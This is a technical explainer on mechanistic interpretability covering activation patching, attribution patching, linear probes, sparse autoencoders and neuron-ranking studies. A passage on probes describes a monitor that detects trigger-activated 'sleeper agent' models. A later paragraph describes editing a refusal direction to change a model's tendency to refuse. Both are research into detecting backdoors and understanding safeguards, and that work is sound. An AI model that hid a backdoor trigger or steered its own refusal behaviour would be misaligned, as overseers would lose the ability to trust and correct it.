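Sufficiency is also easy to over-interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer activates when both words are present there and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts consist of random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising shows that the neuron alone is sufficient, even though it depends on the head, because its saved activation already reflects what the head did on the clean prompt. Denoising therefore finds a point through which the relevant information passes, but earlier components may have computed that information.

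Nanda considers sufficiency stronger evidence than necessity. This seems right when there are many possible answers, because many kinds of damage can destroy the clean answer but a random disturbance is unlikely to produce it. But the IOI prompts above have only two candidate answers, with logit differences of about x and −x. A patch that only removed the model's preference between them would bring the difference to 0 and score 0.5. A high score in such an experiment might come from lowering the wrong name's logit, so researchers should also check whether the correct name's logit has risen.

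### Direct and total effects

Every patch described so far measures a total effect, because all later layers respond to the new activation. The direct effect is the part that reaches the logits without passing through later components. The two can differ in size and even in sign. If a neuron directly adds 2.0 to the logit difference and causes later layers to subtract 1.8, its total effect is 0.2. At any position before the final token, a neuron's direct effect is zero by definition, because its output can reach the prediction only through later attention layers.

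*Interpretability in the Wild* separates the two effects with path patching. The researchers ran GPT-2 small on an IOI sentence and, along selected paths only, replaced an attention head's output with its output on a sentence with three different names. To measure the head's direct effect, they let the replacement reach the logits through the residual stream and the MLPs but not through other heads. This definition of "direct" is broader than the one in the formula aⱼ × (vⱼ · d)/ρ, which also excludes routes through later MLPs.

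Only a few heads had a large direct effect. Replacing any of three heads sharply reduced the logit difference, and replacing either of two others increased it. The first three heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. The researchers then worked backwards by patching the paths into these heads. They found four heads that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, and other heads that detect the repetition.

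If the model finds the subject by looking for a repeated name, as this account holds, repeating the indirect object as well should confuse it. To test this, the researchers split the two clauses into separate sentences and put a sentence that repeated the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between them. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the additional text was not the cause. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the mechanism, but a correct prediction about new inputs is still good evidence for a causal explanation.

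### Why researchers prefer the logit difference

The same intervention can look important or negligible depending on how one measures the output. Accuracy changes only if the top answer changes. When ten neurons each contribute a little, measuring accuracy may lead one to attribute the whole effect to the neuron that happens to push the correct answer into first place.

The effect of a logit change on a token's probability depends on where the probability started. Adding 2 to the logit raises a probability of 27% to 73%, but raises one of 0.1% only to 0.7%. Measuring probability can also fail to reveal components that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 after corruption, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations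 from the mean, which for harmful heads meant −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads known to oppose the correct name scored −0.022 and went undetected, although it was detected using the logit difference. When they replaced all three occurrences of the names with unrelated ones, the correct name's probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detected using probability.

The logit difference avoids these problems because it is almost linear in the final residual stream. A component that adds 1 to it does so however confident the model already was. It also cancels anything that raises "Mary" and "John" equally, such as a neuron that promotes names in general. However, it needs a sensible alternative answer. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use the negative log probability of the correct token instead, partly because a prompt may have several plausible completions.

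### Estimating effects from gradients

Exact patching requires a separate run for every neuron at every token position. Nanda's attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear approximation.

Let m(a) be the logit difference on the corrupted prompt as a function of one neuron's activation a, with all later layers recomputed. Denoising changes the activation from a_corrupt to a_clean, so the exact effect is m(a_clean) − m(a_corrupt). If m is roughly a straight line between these values, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

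m(a_clean) − m(a_corrupt) ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupt) × m′(a_corrupt),

where m′ is the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes with the activation. A forward pass on each prompt provides the activations, and one backward pass on the corrupted prompt provides the gradients for all neurons at once. For noising, one takes the gradient on the clean prompt and multiplies it by a_corrupt − a_clean. Nanda estimates that for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL, on a prompt of 100 tokens, the method is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use the same approximation to score the connections between components.

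The estimate is exact if m is linear, but it can be very wrong if m levels off. Suppose the logit difference rises one-for-one with a neuron's activation up to 1.2 and then stays flat, and the activation is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The true effect is 1.2. The gradient at 0 is 1, so attribution patching from the corrupted prompt gives 5. The gradient at 5 is 0, so attribution patching from the clean prompt gives 0, and a researcher would discard a neuron that matters. Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives in attention, where a head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token barely responds to a small change. Recomputing the attention weights exactly and approximating only the later steps corrected most of them.

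Attribution patching can also fail when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. In the example above, where they were 2.0 and −1.8, a 10% overestimate of the indirect effect would reduce the estimated total from 0.2 to 0.02. Kramár and colleagues describe three neurons that the method ranked far too low. For two of them, the direct effects were about 5 and 12 times the total effects. As a remedy, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute scores. A third weakness is that a linear approximation is less reliable for large changes. In Nanda's IOI experiments, attribution patching worked well for individual heads and most layer outputs, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP.

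Integrated gradients deal with a levelling-off function by averaging the gradient over the whole range between the two activations:

(a_clean − a_corrupt) × ∫₀¹ m′(a_corrupt + α(a_clean − a_corrupt)) dα.

For a single neuron with everything else held fixed, this integral is exactly m(a_clean) − m(a_corrupt), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, one approximates it with a limited number of points. With ten equally spaced points from 0.5 to 5, the neuron in the example has a gradient of 1 at two points and 0 at the other eight, so the estimate is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, which is much better than 0 or 5. But if the function levelled off at 0.4, all ten points would lie on the flat part and the estimate would be 0.

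Computing a separate integral for each neuron would also save no compute compared with exact patching. To score many neurons with the same few passes, one has to change their activations together. The scores then add up to roughly the joint effect of all the changes, but a single neuron's score may differ from the effect of patching that neuron alone.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tested integrated gradients on connections between components. On many tasks, the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than those found with a single gradient, although circuits found by activation patching sometimes did better than both. Arora and colleagues found that RelP, which needs only one backward pass, gave better results in most settings than integrated gradients with ten.

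### A toy model

A small example shows how activation statistics and causal effects can come apart. Take a model whose output is a weighted sum of three neurons (unrelated to the A, B and C in the earlier table):

output = 0 × A + 1.2 × B + 0.5 × C.

| Neuron | Activation | Mean activation | Average loss when zeroed | Average absolute change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 on every input | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
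| B | 5 on one input in ten, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| C | 1.0 on every input | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The neurons rank A, C, B by mean activation and B, C, A by average loss under zero ablation. Neuron A has the highest mean but a weight of 0, so changing its activation cannot affect the output. Neuron B is active on only one input in ten, but zeroing it there removes 5 × 1.2 = 6 from the output, an average of 0.6 over all inputs.

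Zeroing C lowers every output by 0.5, while mean ablation changes nothing because C's activation is always 1.0. Both results are correct, since C contributes to the output but does not help distinguish one input from another. Mean ablation of B lowers the output by 5.4 on the inputs where B is active and raises it by 0.6 on the others. These changes average to zero, which would make B look irrelevant, but their absolute values average 1.08. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute values of their attribution scores before averaging them to avoid the same cancellation.

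Activation patching gives yet another result. If B is active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one, denoising B restores 6 and denoising A or C restores nothing. Attribution patching gives the same results, with (5 − 0) × 1.2 = 6 for B, because this model is linear. If B is inactive on both prompts, all three neurons score 0.

The model could also have two more neurons, D and E, that are both at 3 on every input, and add the larger of the two activations to its output. Zeroing either one changes nothing because the other is still 3, so ablating one neuron at a time would suggest that neither matters. Zeroing both lowers the output by 3. If a corrupted prompt set both to 0, restoring either one would recover the full 3, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Gradients have no unique value here because the two activations are tied. Software that splits the gradient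 equally would give each neuron a score of 1.5. These scores add up to the correct total for the pair, but 1.5 is not the correct effect for either neuron alone.

GPT-2 small shows a similar pattern on the IOI task. Knocking out any one of the later MLPs had little effect, but *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that the model could no longer do the task when all the MLPs after the first were knocked out. From the individual knockouts alone, the later MLPs would have seemed unimportant.

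### The cost in runs and the choice of contrast

Patching every neuron takes a lot of computation. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, and patching each activation would take a separate run. Averaging over many pairs of prompts multiplies the total. The researchers recommend ranking the neurons by attribution score, then patching the top ones to measure their effects exactly. This exposes false positives but misses important neurons that scored too low. To look for those, they patch random subsets of the remaining neurons and calculate a statistical upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed. The bound assumes that the effects of neurons roughly add up, which would not be true for a pair like D and E.

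More computing power does not remove the dependence on the chosen contrast. Patching can find only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", Heimersheim and Nanda's advice implies the following choices:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | which name is the indirect object, and its position |
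| John and Mary … Mary | which name is the indirect object, with its position fixed |
| Mary and John … Alice | whether a name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | all of these together |

The choice of corruption can affect the results considerably. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second occurrence of the subject, they detected only one of the three heads that copy the correct name. When they changed the first subject and the indirect object instead, almost all their methods found all three. In an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they compared two ways of corrupting the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Adding random noise to the subject's embedding produced a clear peak in the effect of MLPs around layer 16. Replacing the subject with another landmark produced a peak only a fifth to a half as high. They recommend replacement because noise may put the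 model in a state it never reaches on real text.

Even a well-chosen contrast covers only a narrow range of text. A neuron that makes the model expect a name after "gave a drink to" may be essential for IOI but score 0 because its activation is the same on both prompts. A component with a large effect may also be polysemantic. Nanda cautions that the heads in the IOI circuit could do something completely different on other text, since the original study examined them only on sentences of this form.

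## The case for studying combinations of neurons: probes and sparse autoencoders

Polysemantic neurons limit what interventions can show as much as what statistics can show, because ablating one can disrupt the model's processing of every kind of text it responds to. Some researchers conclude that the single neuron is the wrong unit to study. Their main argument is the superposition hypothesis, that a model represents more concepts than its activation vectors have dimensions. If so, many neurons must each help represent several concepts, and no statistic or ablation of one such neuron can isolate any of those concepts.

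### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but the model has to represent three topics. A text about law produces the activations (1, 0), a text about cooking produces (0, 1), and a text about sport produces (0.6, 0.8). Each of these vectors has length 1, and a text that is less strongly about a topic produces a shorter vector in the same direction.

If each topic occurs on 1% of tokens and no two occur together, both neurons have an activation frequency of 2%. The first is active for law and sport, the second for cooking and sport. No threshold on either neuron separates sport from both other topics, because sport's activation lies between theirs on each neuron. Ablation doesn't isolate sport either. Zeroing the first neuron erases law and turns sport into (0, 0.8), the same as cooking at 80% strength. Zeroing the second erases cooking and turns sport into law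 at 60% strength.

Adding the two activations gives 1.4 for sport and 1 for each of the others, so a cut-off of 1.2 separates sport from both when each concept is at full strength. Neither neuron can identify sport alone, but their sum can. The activations become ambiguous when topics mix, since law at 0.6 and cooking at 0.8 together also produce (0.6, 0.8). Superposition is therefore useful to a model only if most concepts are absent most of the time. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, in which a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular, so the interference between any two concepts can be much smaller than in this two-neuron example.

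*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise in a network with enough neurons for all its concepts. There is also good evidence that some concepts do not correspond to a single fixed direction. But there is reason to study combinations even without superposition. In the residual stream, no nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so a concept has no particular reason to line up with one coordinate, even if there is room for all of them.

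### Training a linear probe

A linear probe finds a useful combination from labelled examples. Let a be a vector of activations and y a label that is 1 if the text has some property and 0 if it doesn't. The probe estimates the probability of the property as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b))),

where w contains one weight per neuron and b is a constant. With w = (10, 10) and b = −12, a probe for sport in the example above gives 0.88 for sport and 0.12 for law or cooking. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only w and b, to minimise

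−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ × penalty(w).

The first term is large when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. The second term penalizes large weights, and its form affects which neurons the probe seems to identify. An L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values. Reducing a weight from 0.01 to 0 lowers the loss by 0.01λ under L1 but only 0.0001λ under L2. L1 therefore produces a sparse probe, with many weights at exactly zero, while L2 leaves many weights small but nonzero.

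A neuron can carry information even if its weight in the probe is zero. If two neurons always have the same activation, a weight of 1 on one of them gives the same predictions as a weight of 0.5 on each. The L1 penalty is 1 either way, so training may give either neuron a weight of zero. The L2 penalty is 1 for the single weight but 0.5 for the split, so training divides the weight between them. Sajjad and colleagues describe L1 as suited to finding a few specialised neurons and L2 as suited to finding groups, and note that some researchers combine the two. Weights also depend on scale, because a neuron with tiny activations needs a large weight to influence the prediction, so researchers often standardise each neuron's activations before training.

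Another way to make a probe sparse is to choose its neurons first with an activation statistic. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) ranks neurons by the absolute difference between their mean activations on the two classes and trains an L1 probe on the top k. It splits each neuron of a gated MLP into a positive and a negative half, so that a neuron with different roles for positive and negative activations counts as two candidates.

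A probe with thousands of weights may memorise its training data instead of finding information that the model has computed. To test for this, researchers use a control task, in which they give each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then train the same kind of probe to predict it. Suppose a probe for parts of speech is 97% accurate. If the control probe reaches 95%, most of the original accuracy could come from memorising words, but if it reaches only 60%, memorisation is a much less likely explanation.

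Even a probe that passes this test shows only that information can be decoded from the activations. The probe has its own weights, and later layers of the model may not use the activations in the same way. For example, a probe could detect plural subjects perfectly from a neuron that has no effect on later layers because its output vector is zero.

Decodable information is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger such as a particular year appears in the prompt. The detector uses the difference between mean activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions like whether the model was doing something dangerous. Projecting new activations onto this direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. A monitor only has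 to flag such prompts, so it doesn't matter whether the model itself uses that direction.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without the labels that a probe needs. It is a small network trained on activation vectors h from one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Its encoder computes an activation for each of many SAE features, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

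zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ.

Here eᵢ is the direction that SAE feature i reads, and dᵢ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction ĥ. (Many SAEs also add a constant vector.) There are usually several times as many SAE features as dimensions in h. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards sparsity. In the two-neuron example, suppose the dictionary has directions for law, cooking and sport. It can perfectly reconstruct (0.6, 0.8) as sport at 1, or as law at 0.6 plus cooking at 0.8. The activations sum to 1 for sport and 1.4 for law plus cooking, so the sparsity penalty favours sport. This is usually right if concepts rarely occur together, but it is wrong for a text that mixes law with cooking.

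Training usually fixes the length of each dᵢ at 1. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty by making every zᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long, without making the zᵢ any sparser.

The penalty also causes shrinkage. If h is exactly one dictionary direction with strength 1, the SAE minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the SAE feature's activation is 0.8, although the true strength is 1. Newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active SAE features directly. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, with k commonly between 32 and 150. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each SAE feature and leaves any activation above it unchanged.

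L0 is the average number of SAE features active per token. One widely used SAE for Google's Gemma-2-9B has about 131,000 features and an L0 of 114, so fewer than one in a thousand are active on a typical token. A lower L0 makes each reconstruction easier to read but usually less accurate.

The remainder h − ĥ is the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Researchers often report its size as a share of the variance in h, but even a small remainder can contain information that affects the model's predictions. They therefore also replace h with ĥ in the running model and measure how much its predictions worsen. To edit one SAE feature and keep the remainder, researchers can add (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ to the original h, where zᵢ′ is the feature's new activation.

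The sparsity penalty can also distort individual SAE features. Barez and colleagues describe one that is active on words starting with S but not on "short", because a separate SAE feature for "short" has absorbed part of the first one's direction. Activating one SAE feature instead of two lowers the penalty but makes the description "words starting with S" misleading. Other SAE features never activate, and these can make up 10% to 50% of a badly tuned dictionary. Retraining from a different random start can also produce a substantially different dictionary, so SAE features depend partly on the training run as well as on the model being studied.

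### Do SAEs beat simpler probes?

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe trained on them should outperform one trained on raw activations, especially when there are few labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They used activations at the last token of each text, mainly from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose mean activations differed most between the classes and trained a logistic regression on them with an L1 penalty.

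They compared the results by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With dozens of probes to choose from, some SAE probe will look best on any test set by luck. The researchers therefore picked the best method on separate validation data, as a practitioner would, and only then measured its test AUC. They did this once with five standard methods and once with SAE probes added.

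With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average AUC would have fallen slightly. SAE probes also did not improve results on average with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. When labels were randomly flipped, which made the validation data unreliable too, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

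SAE probes also often generalised worse. A single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts and 0.64 on their French translations. The feature did not activate on the French phrase. An SAE feature with a clear description can therefore respond to only some instances of the concept described.

The choice of baseline explains some earlier positive results. SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks when they used each SAE feature's value on the last token, and on 19.6% when they used its maximum over all tokens. But the baseline still had access to only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added an attention probe to the baseline, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes an attention probe as learning one vector that weights the token positions and another that scores them.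 The review *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that studies with positive and negative results also differ in their classifiers and in how they select SAE features, so the findings need not conflict.

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that even the model's true concepts might help a probe only slightly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) examines this on artificial activations built from known concepts. The best SAE detected these concepts with an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of about 0.88, while logistic regression probes averaged 0.974. The size of the gap is uncertain because the probes had labels for every concept and covered only the 4,096 most frequent ones, which are probably easier to detect. But perfect SAE features would have scored 1, so the SAE's shortfall cannot come from a lack of true concepts.

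Part of the problem may be the encoder, which has to find a sparse code in a single step. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaces it with a search that optimises the code for each input separately. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, probes on these codes did better than probes on ordinary SAE features and slightly better than probes on raw activations. The probes on SAE features never did better than those on raw activations.

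A simple probe is therefore the better first choice for a concept that a researcher can already label. The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature with an AUC of 0.82 that was active mainly on punctuation. This led them to discover that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They later found the same pattern with an ordinary probe by looking at the tokens on which it scored highest, but the SAE's features already had descriptions.

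### Patching a probe that detects AI-written text

A probe cannot show that a model uses the information the probe finds, so some researchers follow probing with an intervention. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, did this to study the difference between human-written and AI-written text. They ran BERT without training it further and, after each of BERT's 12 layers, recorded the vector of 768 numbers for the marker at the start of the text, which gave 9,216 numbers per text. They call these numbers "neurons", but, like the neurons in the earlier BERT study, they are coordinates of the hidden state rather than MLP units.

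For each of six AI text generators, the study used 3,750 human texts and 3,750 AI texts and repeated the analysis on 15 different splits of the data. Depending on the generator, a sparse L1 probe selected an average of 58 to 85 coordinates per split, and 45 to 62 coordinates recurred in at least 12 of the 15 splits. A separate L2 probe on all 9,216 coordinates served as the detector. Its accuracy was 90.5% to 98.8%, with an AUC of 0.968 for texts by Cohere's model and 0.992 to 0.999 for the other five. A new probe restricted to the recurring coordinates was 86.5% to 97.2% accurate.

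To patch a human text, the researchers replaced its selected coordinates with those of an AI text from the same domain, such as news or book extracts, and checked whether the detector's classification changed from human to AI. They also patched AI texts with coordinates from human texts, and used random sets of coordinates of the same size for comparison.

| Intervention on the selected coordinates | Result across the six generators | Same intervention on random coordinates |
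|---|---|---|
| Patch AI values into human texts | 1.07% to 8.15% of verdicts flip | 0.08% to 0.79% |
| Patch human values into AI texts | 0.65% to 5.74% of verdicts flip | 0.07% to 0.77% |
| Replace with the mean | accuracy falls by 0.03 to 1.06 percentage points | 0.00 to 0.06 points |

In one example, patching 62 coordinates raised the detector's probability that a human news article was AI-written from 0.7% to 65.4%, but patching didn't change the classification of most texts. Blicharz and Grunwald argue that it is more informative to compare the effect with that of patching random coordinates, because the detector still reads more than 9,000 unchanged values. The ratio was 10 to 16 in the first direction and 7 to 12 in the second. Mean ablation had almost no effect for five generators and caused a clear loss only for Cohere's. They conclude that the signal is redundant and easier to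 inject than to erase.

The detector lost little accuracy, so redundancy is a reasonable conclusion. But the contrast between injecting and erasing is partly due to how the effects were measured. The two classes are equally common, so the overall mean is halfway between the human and AI means, and mean ablation moves a typical text only half as far as patching does. The change in accuracy is also a net figure, so texts the detector newly classifies correctly offset those it newly gets wrong.

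The comparison with random coordinates is less demanding than it seems, too. The detector is linear, so patching a set S changes its score by exactly

Σ wⱼ(donorⱼ − targetⱼ), summed over the coordinates j in S.

The L1 probe selected coordinates that distinguish human from AI text, and the detector learned its weights from the same labels. These coordinates should therefore affect the detector's score more than random ones, regardless of how BERT uses them.

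### Patching SAE features for word relations

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) combines probes and patching with SAEs. It studies four relations between words: synonymy (happy and joyful), antonymy (happy and sad), hypernymy, where the second word is more general (dog and animal), and hyponymy, where it is more specific (dog and beagle). Diera and Scherp put 1,000 word pairs for each relation, and 1,000 unrelated pairs, into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B". They trained probes to identify the relation from the activations of three models.

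For each relation, they ranked the SAE features by the absolute size of their probe coefficients and kept the top 256 for Llama 3.1 8B and the top 296 for the two smaller models, less than 1% of the dictionary. To test sufficiency, they injected these features into the representations of unrelated pairs. To test necessity, they set the features to zero for pairs that had the relation. They measured the probe's logit for the target relation minus its highest logit for any of the other three, and recorded which relation the probe ranked first.

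| Relation (Llama 3.1 8B) | Net rise in share classified as the relation after injection | Share of pairs that lose the correct classification after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 66 points | 24% |
| Antonymy | 79 points | 62% |
| Hypernymy | 69 points | 35% |
| Hyponymy | 75 points | 41% |

Random sets of the same number of SAE features had less than a tenth of the effect. Injection raised the share by at most 9 percentage points in GPT-2 and at most 25 in the smallest model, Pythia-70M. Diera and Scherp report each model's results at the layer with the largest effect, so the effect at a typical layer would be smaller.

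The researchers suggest that Llama represents hypernymy redundantly, because injecting it is easy but removing it is hard, and that hyponymy depends on a more compact set of SAE features. The shares after ablation, 35% and 41%, are too close to be strong evidence for this. The logit differences support it better, since ablation lowered the standardised difference by 0.18 for hypernymy and 0.94 for hyponymy. As in the BERT study, though, the researchers chose what to edit by its weight in a linear probe and then measured a linear probe's response, which makes some effect almost inevitable.

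### An effect on the probe and an effect on the model

Both studies intervene, and both measure a causal effect, but the effect is on a probe's decision. Suppose an edit adds a vector δ to the activations h. The score of a linear probe changes by w · δ. If m is the model's own logit difference, it changes by approximately

∇m(h) · δ,

where ∇m(h) is the gradient that attribution patching uses. Training the probe determines w, while the model's later layers determine the gradient. An edit can have w · δ = 3 and ∇m(h) · δ = 0, in which case it reverses the probe's verdict and leaves the model's next token alone.

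The BERT experiment could not have detected an effect on the model, because Blicharz and Grunwald edited saved vectors and never ran BERT again. In a running model, changing a coordinate after layer 3 would alter the vectors after layers 4 to 12. In the experiment, those later vectors stayed the same, so the probe received a combination of layers that BERT might never produce. BERT itself was not trained for detection and does not output a classification of who wrote a text, so it had no detection behaviour for the coordinates to explain. If someone deployed BERT and the probe together as a detector, the probe's classification would be the system's output, and the patching results would be causal evidence about that system.

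The results therefore support claims about what information the representation contains. A small set of coordinates contains most of the linearly decodable difference between human and AI text, and many other coordinates contain it too. A few hundred SAE features in Llama carry enough information to determine which relation a probe detects. Diera and Scherp say they do not claim an effect on token prediction, and they propose testing for one in future work. Such a test could ablate the SAE features for antonymy while the model runs on the prompt "The opposite of happy is", and measure the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "joyful".

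Arditi and colleagues (2024), as described by Barez and colleagues, ran this kind of test for refusal. They subtracted a model's mean activations on requests it should answer from its mean activations on requests it refuses. The resulting direction can serve as a probe, but the researchers also changed the activations along it during generation, which strongly changed the model's tendency to refuse. This is evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour, although the edit may work through several pathways at once and does not by itself show the mechanism.

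## Do activation statistics predict which neurons matter?

If activation statistics predicted causal effects, researchers could skip most interventions. To test a statistic, they can rank neurons by it, ablate those at one end of the ranking, and compare the damage with that from ablating random neurons.

### Class selectivity in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues, who introduced the class selectivity index, also ran the first well-known test of whether activation statistics predict which units matter. They zeroed units in image classifiers and found little relationship between a unit's selectivity and how much accuracy the network lost without it. Mutual information between the unit's activation and the image's class was no better at predicting the loss in accuracy.

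However, overall accuracy can hide the effect of removing a unit that serves one class. If a network has 100 equally common classes and can no longer recognise one of them, its overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that measured each class separately. Removing the ten units most informative about a class from one layer of AlexNet, an early image network, reduced the probability of detecting that class by more than 40% on average. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that accuracy on other classes often rose to compensate, and that the class whose accuracy fell was not always the one the unit was selective for.

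Amjad and colleagues had a different concern. Their networks were so redundant that removing a single neuron often had a negligible effect, whatever the neuron did. They therefore removed neurons cumulatively, starting from one end of a ranking. They trained small fully connected networks on three image datasets, with 35 or 50 random starting points per setting, and reduced each activation to one bit. For ReLU networks the bit recorded whether the neuron was active. The entropy of this bit depends only on the neuron's activation frequency f:

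H = −f log f − (1 − f) log(1 − f).

The entropy of a neuron's on/off bit is zero if the neuron is always or never active and highest if it is active 50% of the time, so ranking neurons by entropy tests whether activation frequency predicts which ones matter. The other two rankings used the bit's mutual information with the class and a form of class selectivity based on how far the bit's distribution for one class differs from its overall distribution.

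In ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits, removing the neurons with the lowest entropy or mutual information from the whole network did more damage than removing random ones. When the researchers ranked each layer separately, the result reversed. Within a layer of a ReLU network, the neurons with higher mutual information or selectivity were the more important ones. They explain the reversal by the fact that all three statistics tend to be higher in deeper layers, so a ranking of the whole network puts early neurons near the bottom however important they are. They liken this to Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within every group reverses when someone pools the groups. Four hypothetical neurons show how it works:

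| Neuron | Layer | Statistic | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Q | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| R | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| S | 2 | 0.6 | 2 |

Within each layer, the neuron with the higher statistic does more damage, but the correlation between the statistic and the damage across all four is −0.88. Amjad and colleagues advise against comparing these statistics across layers.

Leavitt and Morcos objected to ablation itself. Removing a neuron from a trained network shows how much that network relies on it, but cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. They therefore changed the training loss to

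cross-entropy − αS,

where S is the mean class selectivity index, averaged within each layer and then across layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks per setting.

Penalising selectivity raised the test accuracy of ResNet18 by over 2% on a dataset of small photographs. In ResNet20, the penalty could cut mean selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, or by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity, even slightly, lowered accuracy. Because the penalty could have moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units, the researchers also calculated an upper bound on the selectivity of linear combinations. They concluded that the penalty had suppressed selectivity more generally.

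These networks evidently did not need highly selective units. This does not show whether the selective units in an ordinarily trained network do anything, because a network trained under the penalty may solve the task differently.

Early results on language were just as mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which ablating units selective for linguistic properties hurt performance more than ablating other units, and another in which ablating a "sentiment neuron" had unclear effects. Nandan and colleagues found a large effect when they zeroed universal neurons, but they had selected those neurons by their correlation across models, so the result is only indirect evidence that neurons with high skew and kurtosis are important.

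### Removing the lowest-ranked rows from a language model

Two studies from 2026 test whether mean activation predicts which neurons matter in modern language models, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions. Both use the mean absolute value, so a neuron with large negative activations also ranks highly.

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked the parts of a model by several scores and removed the lowest-ranked parts. If a score is good, removing them should barely affect the model's performance. Each part was a row of a weight matrix, which holds the weights that compute one number in an attention or MLP projection. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 such rows. They ranked all the rows in a single list using 128 short Wikipedia passages, zeroed the lowest 30% (about 413,000 rows), and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of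 the model's average loss per token. The intact model had a perplexity of 10.6, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10.6 equally likely tokens.

Two of the scores, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), are attribution scores. LRP works backwards through the model's layers, dividing the output score among the units of each one. A third ranking averages the ranks from integrated gradients and LRP. Wanda, a pruning score, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input.

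| Ranking | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 5% | Rank stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 101 | |
| Weight size | 1,050,000 | 21,800 | |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 38,100 | 0.9998 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 715,000 | 0.994 |
| LRP | 830 | 611,000 | 0.913 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 653,000 | 0.965 |
| Average of LRP and integrated-gradient ranks | 66.1 | 3,260,000 | 0.945 |

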